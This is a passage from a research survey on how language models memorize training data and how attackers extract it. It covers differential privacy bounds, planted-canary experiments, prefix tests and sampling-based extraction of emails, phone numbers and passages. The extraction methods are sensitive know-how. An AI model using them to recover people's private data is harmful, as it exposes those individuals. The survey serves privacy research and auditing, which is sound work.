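In one of their tasks, each kind of document has a hidden master text, a random string of bits. A training example is the opening of a master text, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped at random. The model later receives another noisy opening of the same text and has to predict the next bit. A model that has seen only one example of the text can't tell which bits are errors and doesn't know which bit it will have to predict, so it has to store all of them, including the errors.

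For any learner whose accuracy approaches the best possible, they prove that

$$I(X; M \mid P) \;\ge\; (1-o(1))\, H(X_S \mid P).$$

Here $X$ is the training set, $M$ is the model, $P$ is the true source of the data, including the master texts, and $X_S$ is the set of one-of-a-kind examples. The right-hand side measures, in bits, what someone who knew $P$ would still not know about those examples, which is mostly their random errors. The left-hand side measures how much that person could learn about the training data from the model. The term $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The model therefore stores nearly all the irrelevant detail in its one-of-a-kind examples.

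They prove this for $n$ examples drawn from $n$ equally common kinds, where about 37% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The mistake in Feldman's theorem doesn't affect this case, because every kind has frequency $1/n$ however many examples of it are drawn.

The theorem measures information in the model and doesn't show that an attacker could extract it efficiently. To test extraction, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data for a related task. By querying them, they recovered on average over 97% of the bits in the single examples.

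A learner needs to memorize less when it has more examples of the same kind. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, found that in one problem the necessary memorization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. In another, each additional example cuts it by a factor of about four. The examples have to be independent. A second copy of the contract with different typing errors helps identify the errors in the first, but an exact duplicate doesn't.

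### How well the assumptions fit large language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many small problems of this type. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, and models represent similar contexts as nearby points, so their training data forms clusters, many with very few examples. Training on trillions of tokens doesn't necessarily change this, because more text also adds new rare topics. In Brown and colleagues' mathematical model, however, the number of kinds of example is fixed, so once the training set is large enough, no kind appears only once.

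Other assumptions fit real language models less well. The theorems apply only to learners whose accuracy is close to the best their data allows, and it is unclear how close real language models come. Brown and colleagues also assume that the kinds are independent. They call this a significant simplification for natural language, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

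When applied to personal information, the theorems' most doubtful assumption is that the learner can't distinguish useful details from irrelevant ones. Odile Farrant's number is recognizably a phone number, and a developer could probably mask it with little effect on how well the model predicts other text. The theorems give a good reason to expect accurate models to memorize some rare text, but they don't show that a model has to memorize phone numbers.

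### Differential privacy and why it covers every prompt

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of a finished model. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

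$P$ is the probability over the randomness in training. One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$ (about 7.4 when epsilon, $\varepsilon$, is 2), plus a small extra allowance, $\delta$ (delta). *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) says that meaningful protection against membership inference needs $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and $\delta$ no larger than one divided by the number of records. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each example on each training update and then adds random noise.

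The definition covers all query-only attacks because $S$ can be any set. For any prompting strategy, including one that chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, let $S$ be the set of models from which it would obtain Marta's phone number. By the inequality, including her note can multiply the attack's chance of success by at most $e^\varepsilon$ and add at most $\delta$. No prompt can exceed this limit, because it can use only what training put into the model. The same limit applies to an attacker who has the weights.

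Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, state the limit for an attacker who sends any number of prompts and then submits a list of guesses. If $\kappa$ is the best chance that such a list would contain the secret without help from the record, then

$$P[\text{success}] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

$\kappa$ is one in 10,000 for a single guess at the last four digits of Marta's number. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, the attacker succeeds at most 0.074% of the time with one guess and at most 7.4% of the time with 100 guesses.

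Differentially private training lowers accuracy on rare cases, because it limits the influence of every record and so keeps the model from memorizing the single examples it has of them. Feldman cites image classifiers that read house numbers with 92.8% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.7% after private training. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that DP-SGD leads to a significantly larger error on rare kinds of data than on the dataset as a whole.

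Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, object that differential privacy limits only the improvement over guessing, so a model may still be quite likely to output a protected text that is easy to predict, such as a passage from a famous book. Che and colleagues largely reconcile this with their own bound, noting that where the two settings are comparable, a differentially private model can leak a secret with high probability only if the secret was already fairly easy to guess. The objection matters a lot to a publisher, who cares whether the text comes out at all, but less to someone with a random password.

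### What happens when a fact occurs in many records

The guarantee compares datasets that differ in one record. If Marta's number appears in five notes, removing it changes five records, and each change can shift the odds by a factor of $e^2$. The combined factor is

$$(e^{2})^5 = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

With five copies, the guarantee therefore weakens from $\varepsilon = 2$ to $\varepsilon = 10$. Multiplying a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing correctly by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, gives more than 1, so the simple bound no longer rules anything out.

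A more careful calculation gives a limit below 1, but not a reassuring one. When $\delta = 0$, each additional copy raises the limit on success from $b$ to

$$\min\!\big(e^{\varepsilon} b,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-b)\big).$$

If the starting chance is one in 10,000, the limit is 0.07% with one copy, 0.5% with two, 4% with three, 30% with four and 90% with five. A real model may leak far less. Experiments with planted secrets show how much repetition matters in practice.

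A guarantee for each record therefore doesn't protect a fact that occurs in many records. Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge in *VaultGemma* that Google's language model of that name can generally supply information that many of its training sequences contain, despite its guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each 1,024-token sequence. A developer could instead treat everything from one user as a single record. That would cover repetition within Odile Farrant's own mailbox, but not the copies of her signature in her colleagues' replies.

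### Why reconstruction is harder than membership inference

Reconstruction means recovering the content of a training record, by prompting or otherwise. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, analysed an attacker who knows every training record except one. If this attacker cannot reconstruct the remaining record, neither can one who can only send prompts.

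The bounds on reconstruction can be much tighter than those on membership inference because an attacker's initial guess is much less likely to be right. Someone testing for membership may start with a 50% chance of being right and needs only one bit of information, whereas reconstructing a long password takes many bits, and differential privacy limits how many the model can reveal about one record. The table applies the bounds of Che and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 2$, $\delta = 0$ and one guess.

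| What the attacker wants | Chance by guessing | Limit with one copy | Limit with five copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the record was in the training data | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| An email address that follows a likely pattern | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| The last four digits of a phone number | 0.01% | 0.07% | 90% |
| A random password of 16 letters and digits | $2 \times 10^{-29}$ | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | $5 \times 10^{-25}$ |

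The same guarantee can thus be nearly useless against membership inference but very strong against password extraction. The password remains safe with five copies, and the bound becomes useless only at about 33 copies. The guarantee gives the guessable email address little protection even with one copy.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that bounds of one form cover all three risks in its title, and that earlier ways of translating $\varepsilon$ into such risks were overly pessimistic. A developer willing to give up protection against membership inference may therefore be able to use a larger $\varepsilon$, which means less noise and a more accurate model.

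Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle tested reconstruction attacks on image classifiers, using an attacker who knew every training image except the target and saw every noisy update during training. The attack began to work well only at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. A better attack could succeed at lower values, so they derived an upper bound for any attack and built a stronger attack that came close to that bound. They found that training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ could differ significantly in how easily the attack reconstructed images, so $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the risk.

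### What theory can't say about an ordinary model

These upper limits hold only if the developer trained with differential privacy, which supplies the $\varepsilon$ in the formulas. The results of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues apply to ordinary training, but they give the minimum memorization for idealized learners. A real model may memorize more than accuracy requires, or less if it falls short of the best possible accuracy.

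The amount a model memorizes also doesn't determine how much an attacker can extract. Che and colleagues describe a model that gives each true token of a secret the same probability as one decoy token. For a 20-token secret, the model assigns the secret far more probability than an untrained model would, but an attacker still faces about a million equally likely candidates, even with access to the weights. They leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a model. For a commercial model without a privacy guarantee, the theorems don't show whether an attacker limited to queries could recover almost nothing or a great deal.

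## Experiments with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how much an ordinary model leaks by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in its training data and then trying to extract them. It is hard to establish why a model memorized text from the web. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, gives the example of a sentence that a model might memorize either because it is simple or because it occurred many times.

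Experimenters who plant a secret choose its content, how often it occurs and when the model trains on it. If they assign the number of copies at random, a consistent difference between secrets with one copy and secrets with 16 must come from the number of copies. Random secrets also make it easier to tell memorization from guessing. A model can produce a real phone number by guessing, but the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number is one in a billion, so even a match that short is strong evidence of memorization.

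### Canaries and the exposure measure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the canary method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), two years before the attack on GPT-2. They trained a network on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store all its training data. It still completed the number correctly when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

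Weaker memorization may show up only in the model's probabilities. To detect it, Carlini and colleagues rank the canary among all the secrets they could have planted in its place, starting with the one the model finds likeliest. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible secrets, the canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

There are $10^9$ possible nine-digit numbers. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is

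$$\log_2 10^9 - \log_2 1 \approx 29.9 \text{ bits},$$

which is the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9. For an attacker who tries candidates in the model's order, each additional bit halves the number of guesses. A number that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1, because it is equally likely to fall in either half of the ranking.

Exposure rose while the network was still getting better at predicting unseen text, and it stopped rising once the network began to overfit. Stopping training before a model overfits therefore doesn't prevent memorization.

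### What exposure means for an attack

A canary can have the highest possible exposure and still be an unlikely output. In one of the 2018 tests, the planted number ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model assigned the sentence a probability of only about one in 25,000. That was about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding would have failed at the first digit, because the model assigned a higher probability to 0 than to 2, the canary's first digit.

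An attacker who can read token probabilities can search more efficiently. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that always extends the likeliest partial number first. It found a fully memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (These estimates come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates, so they can exceed the true maximum of 29.9.)

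The exposure needed for extraction depends on how many secrets are possible. Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real secrets. Their search recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32, but not a credit card number with an estimated exposure of 36. Because there are $10^{16}$ possible card numbers, a card number needs an exposure of about 53 to rank first. The two card numbers they recovered had estimated exposures of 48 and 52.

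Exposure is a sensitive way to compare training methods, but it assumes an attacker who knows the secret's format and can score candidates. An attacker who sees only the model's text output may fail to extract a canary with high exposure. A different prompt might also reveal a canary with low exposure.

### Copies, model size and the size of the corpus

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The model they tested was trained on a billion word sequences. Canaries that occurred only once had negligible exposure. Even a canary that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for their search to find it.

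*Hubble* applied the method to much larger models. Wei and colleagues trained eight models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and with or without planted text. The planted text included book passages, benchmark questions, fictional biographies, real court records and chats under random usernames. They randomly assigned each item between 0 and 256 copies and removed other documents that matched it, so that the counts were accurate. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

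Memorization increased with the number of copies, and larger models needed fewer copies to memorize an item. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, a membership test based on loss had an AUC of 0.54 for biographies with one copy, barely better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.65 with four copies, 0.90 with 16 and 1.0 with 64.

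In two studies published in 2026, researchers planted secrets in models during fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with 1 to 50 copies of each. Their attacker could only send prompts but knew the text that came before each secret. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in several open models, including the small Qwen3-1.7B.

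| Study and model | Training | Copies of each secret | What came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues, Smart Compose | A billion word sequences | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Wei and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens from scratch | 16 | Nearly every personal detail, when the attacker knew the most context |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning to rewrite emails | 16 | The exact code, much of the time |
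| Noor and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B | Three passes over about 83,000 examples | 10 | At least half the secrets |
| Noor and colleagues, Gemma-3-1B | The same | 50 | At least half the secrets |
| Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma-1B | The same | 50 | Fewer than half the secrets |

The number of copies needed to make a secret extractable varies by model. Gemma-3-1B needed up to five times as many copies as two other models fine-tuned on the same data. VaultGemma, which Google had pre-trained with differential privacy, resisted extraction best, although its privacy guarantee doesn't cover data that others add in fine-tuning. The test included only one model of this kind, so it is hard to know whether private pre-training was the reason.

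*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) used a much smaller fine-tuning set, made up of 1,000 maths problems and 100 fictional account records that each appeared one, three or eight times. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this set for six passes. In a test of different prompt wordings without any defence, the model correctly reproduced all three details (email address, phone number and account ID) for 77% to 79% of the records.

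These counts are difficult to extend to commercial models. If only the ratio of copies to corpus size mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, so the real number could be much lower.

### What the unmodified models could already guess

The fictional biographies in *Hubble* listed each person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random identifier. Models trained without the planted text sometimes gave the correct nationality from a name alone, because names and nationalities are correlated on the web.

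A second comparison used biographies that Wei and colleagues had written but left out of the training data. Models trained on the planted biographies assigned higher probabilities to these biographies too than the unmodified models did, because they had learned the template and some typical combinations of details. Researchers therefore need to compare planted and left-out biographies in the same model to measure what it memorized about one person.

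How much an attack extracted depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. The near-perfect results with 16 copies came from attacks that supplied most of the biography, and success fell significantly when the attacker had only a name. A model that could complete the random identifier after the full biography wrote a generic statement instead when given only the name. Attacks recovered email addresses with high accuracy even from a name alone, but some of this success may be guesswork, because the address in the sample biography is just the person's first name at a common email provider.

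Personal details can be extracted from a model even when the training text doesn't repeat them in the same words. When Wei and colleagues reworded every copy of a biography, an attacker who had only the person's name could extract details from the 8-billion-parameter model more easily than when it had been trained on many identical copies. This matters for deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, because a person's details often appear on several differently worded pages. The 1-billion-parameter model didn't reproduce details from reworded biographies in free text, so the effect may depend on model size.

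An experiment with the planted chats tested a less direct kind of leak. Each username belonged to someone with an assigned persona, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, but the training data did not include the persona descriptions. Given a username, the models chose the right persona out of ten about as often as expected by chance. Given a persona, the best model chose the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% by chance. This is closer to attribute inference than to extraction, but it depends on the model having been trained on that person's chats.

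### When the model trains on the secret

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the planted text during only one part of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In versions saved partway through training, memorization rose as the copies appeared, peaked after the last one, and then faded.

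In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analysed the existing Pythia models instead of planting secrets in new ones. When a memorized sequence had more than five copies in the training data, updates from other data tended to undo the memorization, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain it. Memorized sequences with five copies or fewer faced little such interference on average. A rare secret that a model memorizes early may therefore persist, even though models never memorize most rare text.

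The effect of timing also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted each code eight times while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify banking queries. The maximum exposure for a four-digit code is 13.3. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for codes in the last fifth. With a rate that declined during training, the median was 8.8 for the early codes and 1.3 for the late ones.

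The learning rate also declined in *Hubble*, yet secrets planted late in training were still the most exposed. One likely reason is that the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. Another is that training was much longer, so secrets from the first quarter had about 36,000 more steps to fade, while the whole banking run lasted 313 steps. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training, which seems reasonable for long runs like theirs but could backfire in a short fine-tuning run with a declining rate.

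### How other people's data changes the result

Later training can make a model output data that it did not output right after training on it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They had inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive into the text, each only once, after checking that the original model didn't already output them. At regular points in training, they prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of ordinary web text and looked for the addresses in its replies. Up to a third of the memorization they found involved addresses that the model did not output right after training on them but did output later.

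The addresses usually became extractable because the model later trained on text with similar names. When Borkar and colleagues deleted later training text that contained names from these addresses and repeated that stretch of training, the model no longer output 167 of the 177 addresses. So if a model trains on Odile Farrant's address once and doesn't output it, further training on text about other people called Odile or Farrant could still make it extractable.

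Adding people to the dataset had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth for each new model. With random sampling, they extracted 5 addresses from the first tenth when the model had trained on that tenth alone, and 39 from the same tenth when it had trained on the full set. With greedy decoding, the counts were 3 and 4. Part of the increase may come from the model writing email addresses more often rather than memorizing any of them better, but the people concerned would be more exposed either way.

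Deleting some addresses also exposed others. Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and sent the same prompts. The new model didn't reveal the deleted addresses, but it revealed some that the first model hadn't. In all five trials, models retrained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than models retrained on unchanged data, so random variation between training runs didn't explain the result. The first model had already found the newly exposed addresses easy to predict, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start. After four rounds of deletion, these prompts extracted no more addresses. Deletion protected the people whose addresses were removed, but testing the old model couldn't show whom the new one would expose.

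Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries affect each other too. In the banking task, codes with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the codes had four copies, but 13.3 when other codes had more. Wei and colleagues reported very little interference in their models, but they checked only for interference between different kinds of text, such as benchmark questions and biographies. Interference may occur mainly between secrets that look alike, which would include most email addresses and phone numbers.

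### How closely planted secrets resemble real ones

A canary may measure the wrong risk if it enters training differently from real data. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared codes that appeared in both the customer's message and the target reply with codes that appeared only in the reply. When the code was in both, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, about the level of a code the model never trained on. When the code was only in the reply, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies. In the first case, the model had learned to copy the code from the message, so it could produce the code with little memorization.

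A company might fine-tune a model to polish its clerks' drafts. If an employee's phone number is in both the draft and the finished email, the model can copy it from the draft. If the finished email adds the number from a company directory, the model has to memorize it to predict it. An audit would miss this risk of memorization if all its canaries (planted secrets) appeared in both the draft and the finished email.

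Models may memorize random codes more or less easily than real records, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their results don't measure the extraction risk for natural private data. The court records in *Hubble* offer some reassurance, since they are real text and gave results broadly similar to those for the fictional biographies.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns model size. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an ordinarily trained 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most planted book passages almost word for word after 128 exposures, and that recall grew with model size. *Apertus* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model showed no more memorization of planted books than of unrelated ones. But its developers trained it with a method designed to prevent memorization, so the result is weak evidence of how a model of that size would behave after ordinary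 training.

Most of these experiments also give the attacker the words that came before the secret, so they measure discoverable memorization. Borkar and colleagues come closer to a real attack by prompting the model with snippets of unrelated web text. Their most productive run extracted 283 addresses with 25,000 prompts.

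## Audits of models whose training data is public

When a developer publishes a model's whole training set, researchers can test for memorization of real text as well as planted secrets. They can also check whether the model's outputs are copies by searching for them in the training set. Few developers publish this data, and most of the evidence comes from models that research groups built for study.

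### The prefix test

In the standard test of discoverable memorization, researchers give the model 50 tokens of a training passage (the prefix) and check whether it returns the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 English words. Researchers usually use greedy decoding, so each prefix has only one output to check.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues used a version of this test to find out what makes models memorize more. They studied the four models in the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million parameters to 6 billion (GPT-J-6B) and were all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested about 500,000 passages, with prefixes of up to 450 tokens. They deliberately included many passages that occur hundreds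 of times in the Pile.

Larger models memorized more. The share of passages they completed rose by 19 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size. Larger models' greater skill at predicting text in general doesn't explain this result. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained on different web text, completed about 6%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

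Models also completed passages more often when the training data contained more copies of them. The share of passages completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 had about the same effect as going from 50 to 500. In rare cases, models completed passages that had only a few copies.

Longer prefixes also extracted more text. GPT-J completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A model may therefore have memorized a passage that it doesn't reproduce in the standard test. Attackers are unlikely to have 450 tokens of the true text, though, so this finding matters more to auditors.

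These percentages are high because the sample was full of repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues instead drew passages at random from the Pile and used long prefixes, GPT-J completed 7% of them, the smallest GPT-Neo model 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. They concluded that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

The pattern was less regular in other model families. T5, a Google model family that learns by filling in gaps in text, memorized about a tenth as much as GPT-Neo models of similar size. T5 also memorized passages with about 140 copies more often than passages with about 180, because the passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini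 and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful data preparation had reduced memorization or OPT had memorized other text instead.

The prefix test also misses some copying because it counts only the true continuation. For passages that appeared 100 times in the training data, models produced the true continuation 15.8% of the time, but 32.6% of their outputs appeared somewhere in that data.

### A billion tokens from each of nine models

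Nasr and colleagues searched the whole training set in this way, but prompted the models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia instead of true prefixes. They collected a billion tokens of output from each of nine open models and looked for any run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in that model's training data, ignoring trivial matches such as blank space and lists of numbers. To make the search fast enough, they built a suffix array, an index that holds every starting point in the training text in sorted order, so a program can look up a string much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

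| Model | Parameters | Share of output tokens in copied runs | Different 50-token strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.16% | 365,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.24% | 445,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.22% | 591,000 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.45% | 811,000 |
| Pythia, duplicates removed | 1.4 billion | 0.58% | 838,000 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.55% | 1,281,000 |
| Pythia, duplicates removed | 6.9 billion | 0.60% | 1,314,000 |
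| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.77% | 1,597,000 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.44% | 2,900,000 |

The percentages measure how much of a model's output is copied from its training data, so they don't show how much of that data the model has memorized. A model that repeatedly recited one software licence would have a high percentage but reveal almost none of its training data. The number of distinct memorized strings is more informative, and it ranges from hundreds of thousands to millions.

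The attack was similar to the 2020 attack on GPT-2, which had looked much weaker because the researchers had no training set to search. They could count only the 600 or so outputs they confirmed by hand, and GPT-2 probably reproduced far more training text than that.

Nasr and colleagues also tried to estimate how many memorized strings they would find if they kept generating text indefinitely. They used the Good-Turing method, which uses how often each string has appeared so far to estimate how likely the next memorized string is to be new. They chose it over the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to mark some, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch. That method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, whereas a model outputs some memorized strings far more often than others. From a billion tokens of GPT-J's output, the Good-Turing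 method predicted about 3.6 million memorized strings, but the researchers found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

A short audit can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia-1.4B produced new memorized strings faster than GPT-J at first, but it began to run out of new ones sooner, and GPT-J had memorized more in total.

For GPT-J, Nasr and colleagues compared this attack with the prefix test on the same 16,647 passages, many of which were repeated text. The prefix test had found 5,010 memorized passages. Random prompts recovered 1,799 of those, along with 618 that the prefix test had missed. An outsider with no training text and plenty of queries can therefore extract a large part of what an auditor can, but nearly two thirds of the passages found by the prefix test did not appear even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. Nasr and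 colleagues suspect that the prefix test missed the 618 because it used greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation for each prefix.

### How many attempts a passage takes

The formula for repeated sampling also gives the number of attempts that an attacker needs. If each attempt produces the passage with probability $q$, then to succeed at least once in $n$ attempts with probability $p$ the attacker needs

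$$1-(1-q)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-q)^n \le 1-p.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by $\log(1-q)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

For $q = 0.001$ and $p = 0.9$ this is

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.1}{\log 0.999} \approx \frac{-2.3026}{-0.0010005} \approx 2{,}300.$$

A 50% chance takes only about 700 attempts. When $q$ is small, halving it doubles the number of attempts.

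*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the prefix test with this formula. A researcher who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate $q$ from one pass through the passage instead of sending 2,300 queries.

One example shows how greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage. Pythia-12B ranked the true token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked it second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step instead produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

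Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia-2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia-12B. Repeated sampling could eventually extract 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. Further attempts would not raise the sampling figures, because this method chooses only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step and can't produce a passage that requires any other token.

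Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from someone who samples only a few times. If a passage counts only when it has a 99.9% chance of appearing, Pythia-2.8B needed more than 169 attempts per passage before sampling matched the greedy rate. The two methods can rank models differently. Pythia-1B leaked more than GPT-Neo-1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of attempts.

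With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that Pythia-2.8B had not trained on. The model had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 attempts for 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. This suggests that luck does not explain most of the Enron result, but the comparison is rough because the unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset and may have been harder or easier to predict than office email.

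The formula also works for models that don't generate text from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in a text over several steps, multiplying the probability of each true token at the step where the model fills it in.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact match is a strict standard. A model that changes one comma in a 50-token passage fails the test, though most readers wouldn't notice the difference. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations that are close to the original. Let $d(v,y)$ be the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a continuation $v$ into the true continuation $y$. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference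 allowed, the near-verbatim risk is

$$q_\varepsilon(y \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_{v:\; d(v,y)\le \varepsilon} q(v \mid \text{prefix}).$$

In one example, Meta's Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact text has a probability of 0.143. Two slightly altered versions have probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the chance of getting one of the three is at least 0.358. For a 90% chance of success, an attacker would need 15 attempts to get the exact text but 6 to get any of the three.

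Computing the full sum is impossible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token passage by at most two replaced tokens. Estimating the risk by sampling can take about 100,000 samples for each passage. Cooper and colleagues build the continuation one token at a time, keep only the 20 or so most likely partial versions at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough. This method can miss some versions, so its total is a minimum estimate of the risk, but it takes only about as much computation as 20 samples.

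They applied this to OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia passages. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001, and found that 1.42% were extractable verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim. Some passages had a verbatim risk of zero but a near-verbatim risk above 0.85. This can happen when the model reproduces everything except one token, which it never outputs.

Near-verbatim risk is a good measure for books and articles, but its usefulness for personal details depends on where the errors are. A model that reproduces a clerk's email with one word changed but the phone number intact has still exposed the number. If the error is in the number, anyone who calls it may reach a stranger. A phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so an auditor who allows five wrong tokens in a passage should check the number separately.

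Image generators produce near copies too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, attacked models that turn random noise into a picture step by step. They prompted Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with the captions of images that occurred many times in its training data. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the recovered images included portraits and company logos. They also recovered 1,280 images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this attack needed a training set to search and several models trained on different parts of it, which an attacker who could only query the model wouldn't have. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found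 an attack that needed much less computation and showed that newer systems still reproduced some training images largely intact, even when their developers had removed duplicates.

### The dispute over what counts as extraction

When a model completes a long, distinctive passage, researchers often infer that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of the GPT-2 design, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and collected passages whose last 25 tokens the model could complete from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

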